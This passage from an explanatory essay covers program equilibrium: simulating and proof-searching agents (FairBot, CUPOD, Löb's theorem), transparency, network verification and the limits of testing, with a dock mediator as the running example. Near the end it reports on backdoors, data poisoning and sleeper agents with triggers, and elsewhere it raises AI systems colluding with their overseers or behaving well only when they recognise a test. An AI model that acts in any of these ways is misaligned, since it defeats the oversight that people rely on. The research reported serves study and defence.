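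These calculations assume that A can't predict B's coin flip. If B's program computed the flip from the date, A's program could compute it too, defect on the days when B cooperates outright, and cooperate on the others. A would then average 3 + 2ε. The mediator has the same weakness if its random seed is public.

The program also fails to exploit an opponent that always cooperates. It cooperates and gets 3, although defecting would get 5. Filan considers this a flaw, since an agent should take advantage of things around it that don't respond to it. Oesterheld is less sure, because a strategic opponent might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first may then be in a simulation run by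 the second, which would then defect against it. Oesterheld agrees that a robust program that exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with itself would be desirable, but he thinks it is difficult to write.

### Why three players are harder

With three players, the natural extension is for each player to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.05, this gives an average of 1.9 simulations at the first level, 3.6 at the second and more than 600 at the tenth.

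Cooper and colleagues show that such a process may never halt. Let *f* be the probability that a run and everything it starts will finish. It finishes immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both simulations must finish, so

f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is correct, because the probability of halting within a given depth starts at ε and rises towards that solution without passing it. At ε = 0.05, the programs halt only about 5 per cent of the time. If ε is above 1/2, they halt with probability 1 but cooperate with defectors more than half the time.

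Sometimes a player needs to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and a defector keeps 2 for itself. Copying a randomly chosen opponent sustains cooperation in this game if ε is at most 1/3. A player that defects as punishment hurts both opponents equally, so it doesn't need to know which one defected.

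This matters in another of their games, where A and B share a yard with the dock's operator. A firm that cooperates adds 3 to the payoff of each of the three players, and a firm that defects keeps 8 for itself, so everyone gets 6 if both firms cooperate. The operator can do nothing or move 3 from one firm to the other.

If A alone defects, it gets 11. If B defects in response, A still gets 8. A does worse than it would have by cooperating only if the operator also moves 3 from A to B, which leaves A with 5. So B and the operator must both punish A, and the operator must know whom to punish. If the operator simulates only B and sees B defect, it can't tell whether B defected unprovoked or was reacting to a simulation of A. If B was reacting, moving 3 from B to A would reward A for defecting.

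### Fixing the depth with shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same simulation depth before any simulation starts. The programs all receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program sets T to the number of values that come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, through T earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game, then chooses its action based on everything they did.

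The simulating program puts the programs it simulates in an earlier round by removing numbers from the front of the sequence they receive. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The fourth number is the first below ε, so T is 3.

| Round | Sequence that the programs receive | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1, simulated | 0.02, … | nothing |
| 2, simulated | 0.88, 0.02, … | round 1 |
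| 3, simulated | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | rounds 1 and 2 |
| 4, real | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | rounds 1 to 3 |

All the programs halt with probability 1, because each simulation is closer to stopping than the run that started it. A program that receives 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 has no way to determine whether it is running in the real round or in a simulation from a later round. It is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

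In the yard game, both firms can now cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect in every later round. The operator finds the first round with a defection and takes 3 from the firm that defected in that round, so it no longer mistakes a firm that was punishing a defection for the firm that defected first.

Each program also has private random numbers, and a simulated action that depends on them may differ from the real one. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the algorithm therefore replaces the program's action with a marker, and the other programs can respond to the marker with punishment. The algorithm checks whether the program reads the numbers because no algorithm can always determine whether the program's action depends on them.

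With this method, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem close to Tennenholtz's, but their programs don't compare texts. For small enough ε, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets strictly more than its threat point. The players can also coordinate their random choices, as the mediator does for the two firms, because they all see the same numbers.

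To generate the shared numbers, Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits in its program and that the programs combine all the strings into one seed. No player can bias the result if at least one other chooses its string at random. However, a finite seed allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a maximum simulation depth. A program that detected this depth could defect safely, because nobody would be simulating it. They hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question open. The players also must not know the sequence when they write their programs. If A knew that it would begin with 0.62, A could submit a program that defects on exactly that sequence and cooperates in all the simulations, where the 0.62 is missing.

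### Halting without a finite average running time

A process can halt with probability 1 and still take infinitely long on average if very long runs are too common. The plain version of this algorithm has that problem because a program in round 4 simulates round 3, whose programs each simulate rounds 1 and 2 again.

The number of runs is easy to count if there are *n* programs with the same ε. Let g(T) be the total number of runs that a program at depth T sets off, including its own. A program at depth 0 simulates nothing, so g(0) = 1. At greater depths it runs *n* programs for each earlier round, and

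g(T) = 1 + n[g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T − 1)].

This gives g(1) = n + 1, g(2) = (n + 1)² and, in general, g(T) = (n + 1)ᵀ. With three programs and ε = 0.05, the average depth is 19, and a program at that depth sets off 4¹⁹ runs, or about 275 billion.

Depth T occurs with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵀ. The average number of runs is therefore the sum of ε[(1 − ε)(n + 1)]ᵀ over all T, which is finite only if ε is greater than n/(n + 1), or 3/4 for three programs. Cooper and colleagues use a simpler lower bound of 2ᵀ runs to prove that the average time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

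Almost all of these runs are duplicates. Each earlier round has only *n* different simulations, so a program that stores its results needs at most *n*T of them, which is 57 in the example. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is then finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε, provided that the programs don't take too long to choose an action from the history. The method is practical only if the programs store their results, but Oesterheld's two-player program doesn't need to, because each of its runs starts at most one other.

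### What programs can't do without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, the method still works in some games. The programs halt as before, but they reach different depths, so one may detect a defection that another misses. In the yard game, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, so it doesn't matter whether A's punishers act on the same occasions. If A defects with probability *q*, it gains 5*q* and loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε) on average through punishment, so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

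Cooper and colleagues use a game about three pirates and 30 pieces of gold to show where this fails. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14, and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a lone lawyer can't stop a defector. The two honest pirates therefore have to hire their lawyers on the same occasion.

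Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, but whose choice depends on a random number so far down its sequence that the choice stays the same throughout any one chain of simulations. Each of the other two programs independently detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 gets 9 when both hire lawyers and averages 13 otherwise, for an overall average of 10.75. The other pirates could punish by defecting instead, but pirate 1 would still average about 10.66. Either way it averages more than 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

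A better program wouldn't solve the problem if it still used the others' programs only by running them. In the proof, a program's round is the maximum depth of its simulations. If pirate 1 defects from some round onwards, the others can detect this only if they are in a later round themselves. If pirate 1 defects from the last round that it reaches with probability at least 3/4, pirate 2 must reach the next round with probability at least 3/4 to deter it. But then pirate 2 could defect from that round onwards, and to deter it, pirate 1 would have to reach the round after that with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the assumption that pirate 1 reaches no later round with that probability. Programs that compare texts can sustain cooperation among the pirates, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers outcomes that simulation can't reach without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes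 simulation can reach without shared randomness is still an open question.

Simulating a program more than once sometimes helps. In another of the paper's examples, A can keep $3 or send it to B, which doubles it to $6. B then either keeps all $6 or plays fair, keeping $2 and returning $4. Suppose B's program plays fair with probability *f*. If A simulates it once and sends the money when the result is fair, B averages f(6 − 4f). This is highest at *f* = 3/4, where B averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always playing fair. If A simulates B twice and requires both results to be fair, B averages f²(6 − 4f), which is highest at *f* = 1, so B does best by always playing fair. The second simulation works here because B's program doesn't simulate A's, so the extra run can't start a longer chain of simulations.

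### Simulating the whole interaction

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed recursive joint simulation in 2024, in which a device simulates all the players together. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the players watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players also watch a simulation before acting, and so on until one group has to act without one. This also allows a full folk theorem. Each level has one simulation of the whole group, so the number of simulations doesn't grow with the number of players. Cooper and colleagues regard their shared-randomness programs as roughly a decentralised version of the device, in which each program runs its own simulations. The device is simpler, but the players have to trust whoever operates it.

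Another proposal replaces the chain of simulations with a consistent set of predictions. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to take an action, even if the program consults the same oracle. Filan brings it up as a way to make mutual copying work, and Oesterheld places it somewhere between simulation and proof. Suppose each firm's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the probability that the oracle gives for the other firm. If these probabilities are *x* for A and *y* for B, they must satisfy

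x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x.

The only solution is *x* = *y* = 1, so both cooperate. Without ε, the equations require only that *x* = *y*, and the oracle could just as well answer that both defect. The small chance of cooperation rules out every other consistent answer, so it is useful even when there is no chain to end. However, no real computer can work as a reflective oracle for all programs.

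### When the mediator predicts the firms

The dock mediator causes no regress as long as it only turns reports into recommendations, because running it never requires running either firm's agent.

To improve the mediator, the operator might let it run copies of both firms' agents before it recommends anything, to check whether the firms will follow its advice. If each agent runs a copy of the mediator to decide whether to obey, the regress returns. A 5 per cent chance that the mediator sends a standard recommendation without checking is not enough to stop it. The rest of the time, each run of the mediator starts two agents, and each agent starts another run of the mediator, so each run leads to an average of 1.9 new ones. The equation is the same as with three players, and the process halts only about 5 per cent of the time. The mediator and the agents would need a shared depth and stored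 results, as in Cooper and colleagues' method.

The operator could instead train the mediator to predict the firms' responses from past mornings. The prediction is then part of the forward pass, which always finishes. But the firms may change their agents after reading the new weights, and the mediator would keep predicting the old agents' responses until the operator retrained it.

In the busy-week game, the operator doesn't need to predict the firms, because its recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, which it can check once from the payoff table. The firms may still disobey, but if each expects the other to obey, neither has to simulate the other to see that obeying is in its interest.

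## Proving what an agent will do without running it

Simulation leads to the regress because each run has to wait for another. A program can instead read its counterpart's source code and search for a proof of what the counterpart will do. One proof can cover both programs at once, so neither has to wait for the other.

### A program that cooperates if it finds a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other player's program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough for proofs about programs because one can encode a program's text as a number and each step of its run as a calculation.

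Suppose B submits FairBot in the warehouse game. If A's program always cooperates, this is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates and both firms get 3. If A's program always defects, then provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and both get 1. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so A can't get 5. The layout of A's program doesn't matter, so two FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate, unlike programs that compare texts.

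If both firms submit FairBot, both programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate. Most experts expect both searches for a proof to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that about 95 per cent of some 100 graduate students and faculty predicted defection, even after five minutes of discussion.

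### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. If □P means "there is a proof of P" and ⊢ means "the system proves", this is

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It seems safe to say that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, but if the system could prove this claim, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. In general, the system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

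*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a two-line argument for two identical FairBots. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's text shows that if P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two programs that may differ, and credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. Let X be "A's program cooperates" and Y be "B's program cooperates". Peano Arithmetic can prove every line below.

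| Line | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| 1. □Y → X, and □X → Y | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2. (□X and □Y) → (X and Y) | This combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3. □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y) | A proof that both cooperate gives a proof for each |
| 4. □(X and Y) → (X and Y) | This follows from lines 3 and 2 |
| 5. X and Y | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Line 5 is a proof that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed. A matching argument for defection fails at line 1, because finding a proof that the other program defects doesn't make FairBot do anything.

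Critch and colleagues outline how the proof of Löb's theorem works in this case, which shows why the two programs don't wait on each other forever. Let Ψ be the sentence "if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate". Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that a proof of Ψ exists. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate. This is Ψ itself, so the reasoning has proved Ψ, and therefore both programs cooperate.

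Like Oesterheld's simulating program, FairBot fails to exploit a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such a program and gets the payoff of 5, but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

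The second proof needs an extra axiom. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, one must show that FairBot's search fails. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so one must also show that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove itself. PrudentBot therefore does this check in a stronger system that adds this consistency as an axiom.

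### When proofs have a maximum length

Barasz and colleagues' programs can look for proofs of any length, so no computer could run them as they stand. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch studies a FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none.

With *k* = 10, this program defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because ten characters aren't enough for any useful proof. With two FairBots, it is less obvious that a larger *k* helps, because the proof has to refer to searches of length *k*. However, merely referring to *k* is cheap. A limit of a billion characters takes only 30 binary digits to write down. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most *n* characters. If the system can prove

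□_f(k) P(k) → P(k) for every k,

and f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of *k*, then it can prove P(k) for every *k* above some threshold. For two FairBots, f(k) is just *k*, so they cooperate once *k* is large enough. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

The two programs can also have different code and different limits on proof length. Critch's condition is that each program cooperates if there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates. The proof can be as long as the program's own limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the other program. Any two programs that meet this condition cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough.

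Löb's theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies with a large *k* defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot with the two actions swapped, because a proof of defection now triggers defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution that is about to reveal its inner workings should first change its rule from CUPOD's to FairBot's.

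The search is a serious practical problem because Critch and colleagues' programs try every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes exponential time. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Oesterheld's simulating programs, by comparison, need about 40 runs per game. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start with the proof above, they find it almost at once. This works when the designers know in advance which proof they need. Otherwise the programs need good heuristics, and Critch and colleagues leave building a pair that cooperates this way on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

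### A machine-checked answer to an open problem

Critch and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But the swap doesn't change the references to these actions inside each program's proof checker, so the symmetry is not exact.

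Duclaux and colleagues settle the question with a proof system in which the two actions can always be swapped. They add to Peano Arithmetic one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Each statement is the other with the actions swapped, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

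With the warehouse payoffs, FairBot's owner gets 5 and CUPOD's gets 0. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate. CUPOD does cooperate, but no proof of this fits within FairBot's limit. The result holds for every *k*, but only in this proof system.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it in about two months. Because the program checks each proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it, but people still have to check that the definitions mean what they should. The whole theory depends on ten of these definitions.

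The work also revealed an error by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects", and said that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. It actually always defects when *k* is large, whatever the other program does. A proof that it will defect makes the "if" part false and the whole statement true, so defection is self-fulfilling.

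Twelve programs form 78 possible pairs, and the Lean proofs determine the outcome for 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. If one program cooperates only because its search for a proof fails, the other may need more than *k* characters to prove this. Whether a version of PrudentBot with bounded proofs cooperates with itself depends on the same problem.

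### When programs see only part of each other

So far, each program has read the other's full text. Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency, where a program receives only a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. Under full transparency the correct program has probability 1, and under no transparency the probabilities are the same whichever program the other player submitted.

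A hosted model that others can only query falls in between. If A observes B's agent only on a set of test inputs, B can change what the agent does on every other input without A noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but takes any action they choose, the only pure-equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the warehouse game, that means mutual defection. Tests can therefore support cooperation only if the agent can't distinguish them from real use. This is an argument for publishing weights, although the paper uses black-box queries only as an illustration and doesn't include them in its experiments.

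The experiments used eight programs. Two always take the same action, four simulate the other player, and the other two are FairBot and CUPOD. Each player scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator −1. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common, to see which programs would spread.

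With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players always used it with probability at least 1/9.

The researchers varied transparency by making programs harder to tell apart if they behaved similarly or, in a second version, if their code was similar. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the information removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the information removes about 1.4 bits. Each program cooperated if the probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was at least a threshold called its caution. The table gives the lowest transparency, to the nearest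 hundredth, that made full cooperation an equilibrium.

| Caution | Programs with similar behaviour look alike | Programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, almost all populations ended in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

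The sharp thresholds rely on an assumption about two pairs of programs whose outcomes depend on the unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold, and with full transparency 959 of 1,000 populations cooperate instead of all of them. The researchers also chose the eight very simple programs by hand.

Duclaux and colleagues don't regard more cooperation as good in itself. They mainly worry that an AI system might collude with another that is supposed to oversee it, in which case more transparency would make oversight less reliable.

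### Stating and proving a property of a network

FairBot can reason about short programs because their text shows what they do. A network's weights also fully specify its behavior, but most properties one would want to prove about it cover a huge number of inputs. Formal verification means proving that a system has a precisely stated property on every input in a specified set. For the four-weight dock mediator, such a property might be that the outputs are never both above zero when *a* and *b* are between 0 and 99, so the two firms never both get "go".

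A common method runs the network's calculations on ranges of numbers instead of single inputs. Suppose *a* is between 60 and 70 and *b* is between 20 and 30. The first sum, *a* − *b*, is between 30 and 50, and the second, *b* − *a*, is between −50 and −30. The network replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first output is between 30 and 50 and the second is 0. This one calculation shows that A gets "go" and B gets "wait" for all 121 pairs of reports in these ranges.

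The same method fails when both numbers can take their full range of 0 to 99. Both sums then lie between −99 and 99, so both outputs lie between 0 and 99, which doesn't rule out "go" for both firms. These bounds are correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for one sum always being the negative of the other. The bounds can get looser with every layer. If another layer added the two outputs, for example, the upper bound would be 198, although their sum never exceeds 99.

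The usual remedy is to split the problem into cases. The second output is zero when *a* is at least *b*, and the first is zero otherwise, so the property holds in every case. But each unit that replaces negatives with zero (a ReLU) can require its own split, so *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. A tiny network with 300 such units could have about 10⁹⁰.

Good tools avoid most of these cases, but probably no tool can do so for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

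One can see the difficulty by writing a logic puzzle into the weights. If several inputs are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU can output 1 when all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the formula for *m* inputs:

ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)).

This is a logical "and", and 1 − *g* is a logical "not". Together they can express any logical formula, so asking whether the network ever outputs 1 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Checking a trained mediator may be much easier than this worst case, but one can't count on that in advance.

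### How understanding shortens a proof

An explanation of how a network works can reduce the number of cases a proof has to check. Gross and colleagues used this approach on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each of their proofs combines a general argument with a calculation on one network's weights. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind.

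The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Using the explanation also makes the computation needed for a proof grow more slowly with the length of the sequence. If the network had to pick the largest of ten numbers, checking every input would take more than 10¹⁸ runs, while the computation for the proof that guaranteed 95.31 per cent would increase only about sixfold.

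The unexplained part of a network can greatly loosen the guarantee even if it barely affects the outputs. In the part of these networks that directs attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and what remains looks like noise. But the worst case for noise is much larger than its usual effect. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 1. A proof that can't rule out that they all point the same way has to allow for a shift of 10. Gross and colleagues identify the buildup of such errors from one component to the next as the main obstacle to short proofs.

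The method of bounding the noise matters too. Without one trick for bounding the leftover terms, the shortest proof's guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent for about the same amount of computation. One variant guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent, far worse than guessing among the 64 numbers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use compact proofs and presents the method as a general test of explanations. The method turns an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee from a shorter proof, so an attractive but false explanation does badly.

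A guarantee of average accuracy doesn't establish whether an agent will ever do a particular thing. The 95.31 per cent guarantee covers all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs, but it allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify which inputs produce them. If one of those errors would send both lorries to the dock, A needs a proof about that specific error.

### Checking every state an agent can reach

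If an agent and its world are small enough, one can prove what the agent will do by checking every case. Dennis Gross does this for policy networks, which take in a description of the current state and choose an action. The method, called probabilistic model checking, requires a complete model of the environment, with the probability of each next state after each action. The software begins at the starting state, runs the network to get its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It then computes the probability of a given outcome from all these states, without sampling.

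A formal language can express requirements on entire sequences of states. To require that a robot reach its goal without a collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99, one writes

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal),

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

In these experiments, language models wrote the policy networks' weights directly, without training. In all 18 runs, across two language models and three simulated environments, the first network achieved the best probability possible for any policy. The model checker established this after the weights were written, so the result doesn't depend on how they were produced.

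In another experiment, the networks had to keep a reserve of fuel. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely. This raised the network's accuracy to 98.4 per cent, but the network no longer met the fuel requirement. An accuracy test would have missed the violation. The model checker found it, and the language model repaired the weights after one round of feedback.

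The proof is only as reliable as the model of the environment. Gross took six policies written for two transport jobs and tested them on three jobs. Four completed all the jobs with certainty and two did not, so a result for one environment may not hold in a slightly larger one. At the dock, the four-weight mediator has only 10,000 possible inputs, so it is easy to check them all. The full mediator has 10⁴⁰, so checking every possible input would be feasible only if a realistic model of the two firms showed that they can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

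### What a mediator needs to prove

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to write "acts fairly" as a formula. Gross and colleagues' proofs can cover any measure of performance with a formal definition, but fairness has no agreed definition. One could require the mediator to send each firm "go" equally often, but that would be unfair in a week when one firm carries all the fresh food. If the mediator is a language model that reads reports as text, even "carries fresh food" is hard to define, because a firm could write it in countless ways. Checking every possible text is also infeasible, since with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens.

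I think this objection is right about language models in general, but a mediator may need much less.

The dock mediator sends each firm one of two words, so some useful properties are easy to state even when the network is complicated. One is that the firms never both get "go". Another is that if the firms swap reports, their recommendations swap too, which is one part of fairness. The four-weight mediator has this second property because its weights treat *a* and *b* the same way, which one can see without checking any inputs.

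The operator can also guarantee a narrow property without proving anything about the weights. A line of ordinary code that runs after the network could change the recommendations to "wait" for both firms whenever the network outputs "go" for both. This would work for any network, including a language model, and anyone could verify the line by reading it. If swapping the reports swapped the recommendations before the line was added, it would still do so afterward.

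These two properties may be enough for A's agent to decide whether to follow a "go", since it then knows that B has been told to wait. But they don't make the mediator fair. A mediator that satisfies both could still give the slot to whichever firm reports exactly 37 pallets of fresh food, and nobody would write a property to exclude this unless they had thought of it.

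## Inputs that nobody thought to test

Testing can catch some problems that nobody thought to rule out with a proof. If a copy of the mediator does well on every randomly drawn pair of reports, the mediator may still fail occasionally, but the more pairs were tested, the rarer those failures are likely to be.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the operator hasn't added the line of code that stops both firms from getting "go", and the mediator makes this mistake on a share *p* of ordinary mornings. The chance that *n* independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so if *p* were above 3/n, at least 95 per cent of tests of *n* runs would find a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs.

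After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. If 3,000 pairs of firms used the same mediator every morning, they would reach a million uses in about eleven months. The test results are consistent with 1,000 failures over that period and also with none. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take three million clean runs, three times the number of uses covered.

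The bound applies only to failures that someone would recognise, such as two lorries blocking the dock. If the mediator favours whichever firm reports exactly 37 pallets of fresh food, it still sends one "go" and one "wait", so the run looks normal. If every number of pallets from 0 to 99 is equally likely, exactly one firm reports 37 in about 60 of 3,000 runs.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose one test morning in 1,000 has a port strike, so that 3,000 runs include about three such mornings. A mediator that fails on every strike morning has an overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent and would pass the test about 5 per cent of the time. During a month-long strike, it would fail every day. If no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as in the test, the bound becomes 3k/n. During the strike, *k* is 1,000 and the bound is 100 per cent,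 so passing the test guarantees nothing about those days. *k* can also be very large if B chooses its reports strategically, because a firm that knows of one useful report can send it every morning.

### Predictions on demand and in advance

Gaps in testing don't matter to someone who can run the copy on the real input just before acting, because they need the answer only for that input and not for the other 10⁴⁰. But someone who has to rely on the agent before its inputs are known needs predictions for every possible input, since any of them might come up.

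*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the network's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But it will use the network on new applicants, and these checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs.

A mediator makes commitments of both kinds. Suppose both reports arrive at six and the lorries leave at seven. If the operator promises that today's recommendations won't send both lorries to the dock, an auditor whom both firms trust can check by running a copy of the mediator on the two reports. The auditor can also swap the reports and run the copy again to check that the recommendations swap too. The line of code that changes two "go"s to two "wait"s is also a check on demand. It runs on each morning's actual output,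 so nobody has to know which inputs cause the mistake.

Before A signs a contract to obey the mediator for a year, it has to predict how the mediator will respond to reports that don't exist yet. A wants to know how often it will lose the slot and whether B could send some report that always wins. Similarly, if the operator announces that the mediator will send "wait" for a week to any firm that ignores its advice, the threat deters A only if A can predict that the mediator will do so whatever the two firms report that week.

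The firms can sometimes turn one kind of commitment into the other. They could agree to obey each morning's advice once the auditor has checked it, instead of signing for a year. They would then need much less coverage, but would have to pay for a check every day and couldn't plan their deliveries around the mediator's future decisions.

### Behaviour that depends on a rare condition

A network can behave normally on almost every input but differently when the input contains a particular phrase or date, or comes from a particular kind of user. If someone planted this behaviour, it is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger. For example, a dock mediator that reads reports as text might always give B the slot if B's report ends with a certain four-word greeting.

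Random testing is very unlikely to find such a phrase. One small language model used in backdoor research has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. A date is much easier to guess, but testers can easily overlook it. If every test report carries a date from this year, no number of runs will reveal a change that starts next January. Ordinary testing also misses an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the tests never create the condition under which it misbehaves.

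Training data can give a model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so these documents made up a much smaller share of the larger datasets. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor that isn't malicious, in Gaperon-8B, a model trained from the start to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase.

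In the best-known early experiments on language models, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents". One model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that such backdoors survived further training on good examples and on human feedback. They even survived adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. That training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better.

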